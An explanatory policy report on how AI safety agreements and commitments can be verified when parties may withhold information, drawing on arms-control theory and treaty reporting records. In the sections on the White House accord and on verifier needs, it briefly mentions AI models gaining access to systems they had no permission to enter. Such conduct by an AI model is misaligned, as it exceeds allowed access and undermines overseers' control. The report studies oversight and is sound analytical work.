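# Verifying AI Safety Commitments When Parties May Withhold Information

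## What voluntary information-sharing clauses are and where AI agreements contain them

A voluntary information-sharing clause lets a party to an agreement decide whether to provide some information about its own conduct. Arms control and trade treaties have contained such clauses for decades, and several of the main AI safety commitments contain them too. A recent example is the understanding on AI that the United States and China reached in September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but they published no terms on what either side must tell the other.

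The White House announced the deal in a fact sheet that calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name. The fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026) found it equally unclear what notifications each side would give the other, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing added nothing on either point. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave the dialogue and the channel one sentence each. Huizhong Wu of the Associated Press described the Foreign Ministry's one-page statement as light on details in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). On this evidence, each government decides alone whether an event is an incident, whether to report it,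 and how much to tell.

On 26 September, the day after the visit ended, Trump put the American lead over China at a year or more and added, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*. He may have meant the technology itself, since he was also explaining why the US would not slow down. But the Associated Press took the remark as a limit on what Washington would share, and a government that thinks this way about its models will probably volunteer little about their failures. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a post that Stan quotes that the US was committed to dialogue but would not let it "drift toward global governance".

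### What the November meeting settled

The announcements promised another round of the dialogue by November, and Trump and Xi were due to meet that month in Shenzhen, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a New York audience that the governments would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). He said they would also have their direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Exchanging best practices is a modest step, because a country can describe how its laboratories test a model without revealing the results.

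Xi and Trump met on 19 November and announced no major breakthrough. Both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese readout that Bloomberg summarised in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Washington had not yet published its own account. In Global Times' account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control.

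The only specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither Bessent's account nor the readout, as Bloomberg relayed it, defined an incident or listed data to exchange. Officials may have settled these terms in private, but the channel had made no public progress between September and late November.

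The two governments had tried something similar in May 2024, when they met in Geneva to discuss AI. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticised this mismatch. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the new dialogue, Lima was the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached by then, and the Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. A dialogue creates no duty to report, so the new administration broke no reporting promise when it let this one lapse.

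### Verification, declarations and the two kinds of clause

Verification means collecting evidence about a party's conduct and judging whether that conduct meets the party's commitments. The US–China understanding includes no procedure for this. It is closer to what diplomats call a confidence-building measure, an unverified exchange of information meant to reduce suspicion. Such an exchange can still be useful. For example, a phone call during an emergency may prevent a war even if neither side can prove afterwards that the other told the whole truth. But people are mistaken when they cite this type of exchange as evidence that a party is keeping a promise.

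Most verification begins with a declaration, which is a party's own statement of its relevant activities, sites or holdings. A verifier must establish both that the declaration is correct, meaning that what it says is true, and that it is complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing it should cover. Suppose a company declares three data centres and gives the exact number of AI chips in each. An inspector can visit all three and confirm every count, but the company may still own a fourth. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, had this problem in Iraq. Its inspectors checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared during the 1980s and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large enrichment programme that Iraq had never declared.

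Permission to withhold information mainly makes declarations less complete. It doesn't permit a party to lie, so what the party reports can still be correct, and an inspector can still check it. But the verifier can't tell why something was omitted, because a party protecting an innocent trade secret and a party hiding a violation can submit the same incomplete declaration. If withholding were not permitted, an omission would itself be a breach, or at least grounds for a question that the party has to answer.

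The permission to withhold information takes two forms. Under voluntary reporting, a party has no legal duty to report. For example, the United Nations General Assembly has asked states since the early 1990s to report their imports and exports of heavy weapons each year to the Register of Conventional Arms, but a state that sends nothing breaks no law. Under a right to withhold, a party must report but may leave out certain information. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires its members to report their arms exports and imports every year but lets them exclude commercially sensitive or national security information.

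If a state must report and sends nothing, everyone can see that it has defaulted, and even a report full of omissions may show which headings the state left blank. When reporting is voluntary, sending nothing is normal, so an outsider learns little from it. Mandatory reporting with a right to withhold therefore gives a verifier somewhat more information than voluntary reporting, provided that the state has to mark what it left out. Many clauses don't require that, so a reader may not know that anything is missing.

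Either form can appear in an agreement whether or not it is legally binding. A binding treaty can let its members decide whether to share key data, and a purely political pledge can promise full disclosure. Both legal force and discretion over disclosure matter for the AI commitments, which are weak in legal force and vary in how much discretion they allow.

### The Seoul transparency commitment

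The Frontier AI Safety Commitments contain the best-known right to withhold information in an AI agreement. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, made these commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. In the seventh of the eight commitments, they promised to be publicly transparent about how they implement the first six, except where doing so would increase risk or would divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

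Both halves of that exception are defensible. A developer that published exactly how a model failed a test on biological weapons might be giving readers instructions. The commercial ground is easier to stretch, since a company can describe nearly anything about an unreleased model as valuable to competitors. The drafters seem to have anticipated this, because a company is supposed to weigh the harm of disclosure against its benefit to society. The grammar leaves unclear whether this test also applies to the risk ground. But the company does the weighing itself, and the text names nobody who could review the result. Nor does it require the company to state what it has left out or on which ground.

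A second sentence softens the exception by saying that companies should still share the more detailed information they cannot publish with trusted actors, including their home governments or a body those governments appoint, "as appropriate". Read generously, this solves most of the problem, because a government institute would see what the public summary leaves out, so someone outside the company could verify the commitment. But "should" is weaker than the language of commitment in the sentence before it, and "as appropriate" leaves the decision to the company.

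A company's home government is a natural recipient for its secrets but a poor verifier in an agreement between rival states, and tightening the clause's verbs would not change that. If only Washington saw the details of American models and only Beijing saw those of Chinese ones, each government would have to take the other's word. The Seoul formula could work well for domestic oversight if companies followed it, but their practice has been uneven. Drafters have several tighter ways to word such an exception.

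### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, days after the Xi visit, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is about internal control and covers disclosure only as part of that. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which sets out four layers of control. First, each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and to models that break into technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board oversees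 the arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The accord does create reporting duties, but every report goes to the company's own board. The auditor is the only outsider in the four layers, and the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The company therefore appears free to choose who examines it and how. The wording on auditors that The Western Journal quotes also doesn't list any records that a company must open to them. The auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed.

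None of the accord's four layers requires a company to report to the government or the public. Such reporting is voluntary, so a company that neither publishes its auditor's findings nor shows them to an agency still keeps its promise. The accord is weaker here than the Seoul commitments, which make public transparency the default, with exceptions. It is stronger in that an outside auditor is supposed to look at evidence inside the company, whereas a company could satisfy much of the Seoul text with documents it wrote itself.

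A company's board can order managers to answer its questions, but the accord gives no one outside the company that power. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard noted that it is not a new law. The signatories allowed that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. Until a legislature does so, a regulator who wants to see an audit report has to find the authority in some other law or ask the company to share it voluntarily.

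### What a verifier would need to know

The information a verifier needs depends on the promise, but most proposals for checking AI commitments involve the same few items. Advanced AI models need specialised chips, so a verifier would want to know how many a party has, where they are, which of them the party has connected into clusters large enough to fall under the agreement, and what training runs took place on those clusters. A training run is the computation that produces or further trains a model, and engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that the chips carry out. For promises about safety testing, the verifier needs evaluation results and enough detail about the test conditions to interpret them. For promises about control, it needs reports of incidents, such as a model gaining access to a system it had no permission to enter.

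Parties have reasons other than cheating to hide some of these. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms can rent, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A Chinese government that declared every chip its companies own or rent would show Washington where its restrictions are failing.

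How much a gap matters also varies a great deal from item to item. Take an imaginary agreement that caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a party that declares a cluster of 10,000 chips. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. The cluster then performs

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second,

and a run that used all of it would reach the cap after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the party withholds the design of its model, the verifier loses nothing that bears on the cap. If it withholds the dates of the run, the verifier cannot tell a permitted run of three weeks from a forbidden one of three months, unless some other evidence, such as the site's electricity use, fills the hole. And if the party may also leave whole clusters out of its declaration, the sum is correct for the cluster in front of the verifier and says nothing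 about the rest.

The same permission to withhold information can thus be harmless to one commitment in a declaration but make another impossible to check. Anyone who has to draft, operate or judge such an agreement needs to be able to tell which commitments are affected in this way.

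## Choosing what a party may withhold and on what terms

A government that intends to keep its commitments can still have good reason to withhold information from verifiers, because evidence of compliance nearly always reveals something else, such as how quickly the country could put its AI chips to military use in a crisis. Drafters who treat every request for secrecy as a sign of planned cheating may drive away parties that intended to comply.

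### Why access can sink an agreement that both sides want

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why states spend so much on weapons when a negotiated limit would leave both sides better off. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete, because a state could dispel that fear by giving inspectors enough access. Giving that access must therefore harm the state in some way.

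Their model has two states. One could arm itself, and the other watches it and offers it better terms for staying unarmed. In each period the first state can make a secret attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability λ. The watcher learns of a success at once, since the new weapons change the balance of power, and it detects a failed attempt with probability τ. Either way, the cheater loses the better terms. Leaving out a small discount on future payoffs, the first state keeps its promise if

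[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k,

where S is the largest reward the watcher can offer for restraint, G is what the new weapons would gain the cheater, and k is the cost of the attempt.

As an invented example, let λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 0.5. The right side, the temptation to cheat, is 3.5 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so the watcher has to detect at least 28% of failed attempts. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If satellites and spies already catch 30%, the two states can sign without inspections, but if they catch only 10%, the state under watch has to let the watcher see more.

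But inspectors looking for forbidden weapons at a base also see how to attack it. Beyond some level of access, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal, so the other state refuses to allow that much. This ceiling on access is the security requirement. If it corresponds to a 50% detection rate in the example, any access that gives a detection rate between 28% and 50% will do. If it corresponds to 20%, no level of access works, and the two states arm against each other although both would prefer a limit on arms. In the model, a deal is always possible when inspections reveal nothing of military value, however strong the temptation to cheat.

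Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but never their armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the building of a battleship, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspections, which Britain refused. Its Admiralty warned that inspectors might find that some stocks of war material were dangerously low. Britain feared that if this weakness were exposed, France would stop trusting its guarantee of protection against Germany.

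One reason for Iraq's secrecy in the 1990s was Saddam Hussein's personal safety. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to presidential palaces and to its Special Security Office. That office was in charge of concealing the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Hussein, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

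The United States had similar worries about its own secrets. In the early 1980s it proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to American plants. The two sides narrowed the inspections and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. American negotiators understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under the narrower rules but judged the remaining chance of detection good enough.

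Coe and Vaynman show that the trade-off was present in several of the largest arms races in history, but not how often it was the only obstacle to a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* reasonably argues that both sides must be open to a deal before the problem of sharing information safely matters. If they are, the model gives a drafter a useful test. A right to withhold helps if it keeps a damaging secret hidden and leaves detection above the minimum. If it lowers detection below the minimum, the parties may still sign, but the agreement no longer deters cheating.

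### Dual-use technology and the demand for more access

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology, which is called integration. A verifier has to inspect more closely when the uses look alike, and closer inspection exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

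Long-range ballistic missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, and states have limited them. Military and civilian nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but the industry is fairly small, so governments have accepted intensive inspections of it. Warships and aircraft are widespread but recognisable, and agreements on them have relied on national intelligence or on access within set boundaries. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technology that is both hard to recognise and widely used, such as drones, cyber weapons and space technology. States have reached almost no agreements on these.

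In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), a professor and the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, places the computing clusters that train advanced AI uneasily between these groups. He notes that a large cluster helps a verifier because it is a physical installation that draws a lot of power and depends on a narrow supply chain. But the same chips may serve a commercial product and an intelligence agency on the same day, and a monitor measuring the size of a training run may also learn how a laboratory organises its most valuable work.

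Daley then describes a feedback loop. Suppose a laboratory reports only its total chip use each week. A rival with good software could combine those totals with satellite images, electricity data and job advertisements to work out when the laboratory runs its big experiments. The laboratory's government therefore restricts the data. The other side now knows less about compliance, and opponents of the agreement at home use the uncertainty to demand more proof. More proof requires more access, which renews the fear of spying. Better analysis improves both detection and spying, so it doesn't resolve the conflict. A party also has to consider what a rival's future systems might extract from data shared today.

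The loop is a hypothesis, because no AI agreement has run long enough to test it, and the INF negotiators got out of a similar loop by asking for less access. But something like it happened in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to tolerate, not results from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

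Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. A monitoring channel should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the channel collected, kept and passed on. He admits it is still conjecture whether anyone can do this for AI clusters against a hostile state.

### The drafter's choices

A drafter can decide which data a party may withhold by weighing how much harder violations would be to detect without each item against how much its disclosure would expose. Under the imaginary compute cap described earlier, a party could safely withhold a model's design but not the location of a cluster. The clause can list the items or describe a category, such as "sensitive information". A list is harder for a party to interpret too broadly, but a category copes better with technical change. That is useful in AI, where models can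 now gain abilities from extra computation while they answer questions, for example, with no new training run to declare.

The usual grounds for withholding information are commercial secrecy and national security. They reassure hesitant parties, but together they cover nearly everything in an AI data centre. A stricter clause would require the party to name the harm it expects from disclosure, for instance that a floor plan would help a saboteur. That is harder to abuse, although an honest party sometimes can't describe the harm without revealing part of the secret.

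A party will want to judge for itself whether it has grounds to withhold an item, because proving to a rival that the item is secret would mean revealing it. The security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, on its face, allows this for information whose disclosure a member "considers" harmful to its essential security interests. A neutral expert who sees the item in confidence is a better check on abuse, provided both sides trust the expert. A reviewer can test much more if the agreement lets a party withhold only what is "necessary to protect" its interests, rather than what it "considers necessary" to protect them.

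A party may withhold information from its rivals but disclose it to a secretariat, where a secret that would be dangerous in public may be harmless. Coe and Vaynman observe that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off they describe by revealing only whether a state was complying, but a state may doubt that the third party is impartial or able to keep secrets. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty whose technical secretariat must pass everything it receives to both the United States and China. Each of them can then check the secretariat's work, but its main rival sees whatever it discloses.

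An agreement can require a party to flag any information it omits. Flagging takes little effort and lets the verifier ask about the gap, but a flag can itself reveal sensitive information. For example, a note that a party has left out one cluster at a naval base would reveal that the navy has a cluster. Drafters can reduce this risk by requiring flags to state only the category of what was omitted, without places or numbers.

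**Whether the party owes a substitute.** Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may shield sensitive equipment from inspectors but must still help answer their question by other means. Such a duty is a better way than a declaration of good faith to tell whether a party is protecting a secret or avoiding the question. It works only where a substitute exists, so drafters should agree in advance on what would count as one.

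**Reciprocal withholding.** If each party may withhold whatever the other withholds, both have a reason to withhold little. But a dispute over one item could escalate until both stop sharing data. Reciprocity also works badly between unequal parties, because a side with little to report loses little by withholding it. Limiting each party's response to the same category of data would prevent some of the damage.

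**When the right lapses.** Some secrets lose their value quickly, so a drafter can set a date after which the party must release the information. The delay has to suit the agreement's purpose. The cluster in the earlier example reaches its cap in about 29 days. If its owner could withhold the dates of a run for 60 days, the verifier would learn of a violation after the model was finished and perhaps copied. The right can also end on an event, such as credible evidence of a hidden site. This protects routine secrecy, but someone must then decide whether the evidence is credible.

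The table compares five instruments on these choices. SB 53 is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the state adopted in 2025.

| Choice | UN Register of Conventional Arms | Arms Trade Treaty | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data a party may withhold | Everything | Parts of the annual report on arms transfers | Details of how a company carries out its safety promises | Parts of published safety documents | Help with detection in non-party states; some physical access at sensitive sites |
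| Grounds | None needed | Commercial sensitivity, national security | Increased risk; disproportionate commercial harm | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | None needed for help; national security for sites |
| Who judges | The state | The state, since the treaty names no one else | The company | The developer, subject to a lawsuit | The state for help; the secretariat for sites, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |
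| Withheld from | Everyone | Everyone | The public | The public | Other parties for help; foreign inspectors for sites |
| Flag required | No | No | No | Yes, with reasons | No rule |
| Substitute owed | No | No | Details "should" go to trusted actors | Developer keeps the full text | Other checks at sensitive sites; failing those, the chips go off |
| Reciprocity | No rule | No rule | No rule | Does not arise | No rule |
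| When the right lapses | Never | Never | No date | No date | For sites, when checks give too little assurance |

### The case for compulsory disclosure

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, reject voluntary submission of chips for monitoring. They argue that some owners would refuse and that even willing parties wouldn't believe each other, since China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

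Their draft agreement therefore makes most disclosure mandatory. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before starting a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a party must report it, provide all the training code and data with an estimate of the computation, and get written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party must also hand over a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and then update it at least every 90 days. If the agreement's Executive Council calls for an inspection of a suspected site, the host must open it within 24 hours.

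This duty makes an undeclared cluster a breach but doesn't help anyone find one. Scher and colleagues add ways to find them, including chip sales records, whistleblower protections and a ban on deliberately hiding sites from other parties' satellites.

The draft gives legitimate secrets some protection. Secretariat staff examine training data under supervision, a log records who looked at what, and inspectors may not take storage devices away. But the secretariat must forward everything it receives to Washington and Beijing, so these measures protect better against leaks to outsiders than against the rival most likely to exploit the information. Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that this is a serious weakness.

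The 24-hour rule also has a loophole for the United States and China. An inspection needs consensus in the Executive Council, and they are its first members, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. The duty is strict for every other party. Another version of the clause, *Article X* on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires only a majority. A majority of a two-member council is still both members, so this change would help only if the council were larger.

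Even this draft leaves some information-sharing optional. Parties are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous AI activities in countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues reason that every party would watch such countries anyway for its own security. Parties probably would, but they are less likely to share what they find. A government may withhold information to protect a spy or an ally, and an undetected project abroad could defeat the whole agreement.

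The draft also allows lighter access at military and intelligence sites, with more automated checks in place of foreign inspectors. If the secretariat decides that the available checks cannot rule out forbidden training, the owner must switch the chips off and let someone verify that they stay off. This may be the most useful idea in the draft for anyone writing a right to withhold, because it lets a state protect a secret site but denies it the use of the chips there if too much doubt remains.

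### What a strict duty costs in signatures

The main argument against compulsion is that the countries with the most to disclose will refuse to join. Britain's refusal of inspections between the wars and the United States' retreat from its own "anytime, anywhere" proposal are both good evidence for this.

Broader comparisons are less conclusive. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification measures of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union scored highest, at 58.69, and the INF Treaty scored 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has members worldwide but no inspection system, scored 18.82. Wan and colleagues conclude that treaties with many members have weaker verification, even when the weapons are equally dangerous. Strict terms may drive countries away, but Wan and colleagues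 prefer the explanation that two equally matched rivals have more reason to demand proof from each other. The scores also depend on weights the researchers chose themselves.

Strictness is only one of the things governments weigh when deciding whether to join a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes declarations compulsory and lets any member request an inspection of another, and nearly every country has joined it. The Arms Trade Treaty lets its members leave out sensitive information, but neither the United States nor Russia is a member. Timing may also matter. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* summarises Vaynman's latest book as arguing that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

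Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet, and they sketch a path towards it. The United States and China would begin with limited declarations. Later they would make confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, leaving out the models' weights and algorithms, and other countries would start to report voluntarily. Binding limits and verification would follow. Voluntary sharing makes sense as a first stage, but drafters who want it to be temporary should specify in the first text the date or event that ends it. Otherwise any party can block the next stage by choosing to stay in the current one.

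### California's redaction rule

SB 53 requires partial disclosure from companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and those with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

A developer may redact these documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

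A company might remove a test result showing how much its model helped people plan a biological attack. Under the Seoul commitments, it could publish a summary that never mentions the test. Under SB 53, readers should at least learn that the company removed a result about biological risk, and that it did so for public safety. They can then compare this with other companies' redactions or ask why an earlier report included the same figure. The full text remains available as evidence if a dispute arises. This places little burden on an honest company, which already has to know what it is redacting and why.

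The rule has weak points. A company can describe a redaction vaguely and claim that more detail would reveal the secret. The Act creates no routine review of redactions, so people outside the company may never read the full text. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million per violation and apply only to companies above the revenue threshold. A company with billions in revenue might accept that penalty to hide something damaging, although it would also risk public exposure.

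The permission to redact covers only what developers publish. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and large developers must send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The Act contains no permission to redact either, and it exempts both from public records requests, so the state can learn things that the public can't.

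The duty to keep the full text would be the hardest part to copy in an agreement between rival states. California can sue a company that destroys the text, but no court could make the United States or China open its archive, and either could rewrite a file before showing it. To make rewriting detectable, a treaty could require each party to deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the full document when it submits the redacted one. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing useful about a long document but no longer matches if anyone changes a word. It would show whether a document produced years later was the original, but it could not force a party to produce the document.

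## What happened to the data in arms treaties with optional reporting

Drafters who let parties withhold information need to estimate how much those parties will still report. Three arms control arrangements have run long enough to provide an estimate: the Arms Trade Treaty, the UN Register of Conventional Arms, and the yearly returns that members of the Biological Weapons Convention send one another. None of them has a set penalty for governments that report little or nothing. Reporting is a legal duty under the Arms Trade Treaty and voluntary under the Register, while members of the convention still disagree about whether their returns are legally required.

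### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty covers trade in conventional arms, from warships to rifles. Under Article 13(3), members must report the previous year's transfers to the treaty's secretariat by 31 May, but their reports "may exclude commercially sensitive or national security information". The secretariat must distribute the reports to the other members but has no duty under the article to check them.

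*Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025), a Stimson Center study, counts the reports that members of the Arms Trade Treaty filed for 2024. Of the 113 members required to report, 72 had done so by 5 October 2025, four months after the deadline. Twenty-two of the 72 let only the secretariat and other members read their reports. The other 50 published theirs, but 15 of them stated that they had withheld sensitive information. So 35 of the 113 members, or 31%, published a report without stating that they had withheld such information.

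Even some of the 35 reports give little detail. The treaty's recommended form has a box for stating whether anything was withheld, but no state has to use the form. Canada, Greece and the United Kingdom sent the form they fill in for the UN Register, which has no such box. Iceland gave the number of weapons it traded but named none of the countries involved. Costa Rica, Guyana and Mexico named no supplier for any of their imports, and Botswana put "various" for all of its suppliers. None of these five states declared that it had withheld anything, though they may have left the details out through carelessness rather than secrecy.

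Many reports also come late. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) gives the secretariat's figures as of 27 August 2026. The first count in the table below is the one members saw at the first annual conference after the reports were due.

| Year of the transfers | Reports received at first count | Reports received by August 2026 | Share of reports kept private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 72% | 87% | 8% |
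| 2016 | 63% | 79% | 12% |
| 2017 | 54% | 75% | 15% |
| 2018 | 60% | 78% | 22% |
| 2019 | no figure | 77% | 29% |
| 2020 | 54% | 75% | 35% |
| 2021 | 57% | 73% | 34% |
| 2022 | 58% | 73% | 33% |
| 2023 | 57% | 72% | 30% |
| 2024 | 64% | 69% | 31% |
| 2025 | 61% | 61% | 30% |

The reporting rate at first count fell from 72% to 54% in the first three years and has stayed between 54% and 64% since, so reporting seems to have settled at a mediocre level rather than collapsed. The August 2026 column suggests a long decline, and Stohl and Bramlett describe one, but governments have had ten years to send their 2015 reports and only a few months to send those for 2025. Late reports still help historians of the arms trade, but they would be of little use under an AI agreement whose limit a party could break in a month.

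### Private reports and blank entries

The share of private reports rose quickly until 2020 and then levelled off at around 30%. (Stohl and Bramlett, whose counts differ slightly from the secretariat's, found that it rose from 7% to 34% before levelling off.) Other members can still read these reports, so only researchers, journalists and others outside the treaty lose access. They also lose less than the share of private reports suggests, because ten of the 22 states that reported privately on 2024, including China, published some data for the same year through the UN Register. China's Register report covered its exports of major weapons. Stohl and Bramlett wonder whether some of these governments mainly want to keep their small arms exports private.

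During the war in Ukraine, at least five members used the exception to leave out information about weapons they had sent there. Belgium disclosed that it had exported Sidewinder missiles but not how many. The Netherlands did the same for F-16 combat aircraft, an air defence system and heavy machine guns. Australia gave the value of the armed drones it sent but not the number, and Denmark left some quantities blank. Poland excluded its donations to Ukraine altogether.

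Anyone can learn from the Dutch report that Ukraine received F-16s and ask the Dutch government or parliament about them, while Poland's report discloses only that donations took place. Both governments had a plausible reason for withholding details, since Russia would like to know exactly what Ukraine has. Both reports are equally acceptable under the treaty, but the Dutch one shows that a state can protect the sensitive number without hiding the whole transfer. Stohl and Bramlett recommend a similar approach, in which a state reviews each case for information it can still publish, such as a value in place of a quantity.

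### Why importers' reports don't fill the gaps

Every export is another country's import, so an analyst could in principle find omissions by comparing the two countries' reports. The treaty's rules make this difficult in practice because a state may report either the transfers it authorised or the ones that took place. If a country licenses the export of 1,000 rifles in 2024 but ships 600 that year and 400 the next, it may report 1,000 for 2024 while the buyer reports 600, even though neither has hidden anything.

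Stohl and Bramlett's figures allow a rough estimate of how often this could happen. Of the 35 states that published small arms exports for 2024, 17 counted only actual deliveries, as did 27 of the 44 that published small arms imports. If one pairs every such exporter with every such importer, both sides count deliveries in about

17/35 × 27/44 ≈ 30%

of the pairs. In most of the rest, a mismatch could come from the method of counting alone.

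National reporting practices also leave gaps. The Czech Republic leaves out imports from other EU countries because the exporting countries already report them. The United Kingdom reported no arms imports at all for 2015 to 2021, although it was among the ten largest importers of small arms in the late 2010s. When either side keeps its report private, outside analysts cannot compare the two. An AI agreement could avoid much of this by requiring chip sellers and buyers to record the same event, such as delivery, with the same unit and date.

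### What the legal duty added

Small arms transfers offer the clearest comparison between required and requested reporting. The UN has invited all its members to report these transfers to the Register since 2003, while the Arms Trade Treaty requires its parties to report them. *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers* (Costa and Holtom, 2026), a brief for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, compares the two systems in the treaty's first reporting year. That year, 58 states reported small arms transfers under the treaty, and only 23 reported them to the Register. Nine African states had reported small arms transfers to the Register before 2015, and eight more have done so since the treaty took effect.

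This is good evidence that the treaty increased reporting, though the legal duty may not explain all of the difference. States that ratify an arms trade treaty are probably more willing to report than those that don't, and some may have stopped sending small arms data to the Register once they had to report it under the treaty.

More reports did not always mean more detail. Costa and Holtom found that seven states always lump their small arms data together in public reports, and 17 more have done so at least once. Norway and Denmark, for example, listed many of their 2024 exports as going to "multiple states". A reader of such an entry can't tell whether the weapons went to a peaceful ally or a country at war.

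Some of the missing detail is public elsewhere. Costa and Holtom point out that European governments routinely give their own parliaments information that the treaty doesn't call for. The Netherlands publishes the export licences it refuses, with the destination, intended user and reason for each. So when a government leaves information out of an international report, that is weak evidence that it considers the information secret. It may disclose more at home because its parliament demands more.

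The treaty's members have a working group where they can ask about such gaps. Sweden voluntarily explained there why it gives no unit numbers for missile exports, after leaving them out of the Register for decades without a public explanation.

### The UN Register as a comparison

The UN asks all its members to report much the same data to the Register. By October 2025, the Register had received 68 reports on 2024, compared with 72 under the treaty. These totals alone don't show that a legal duty to report makes almost no difference, because the treaty has fewer parties than the UN has members.

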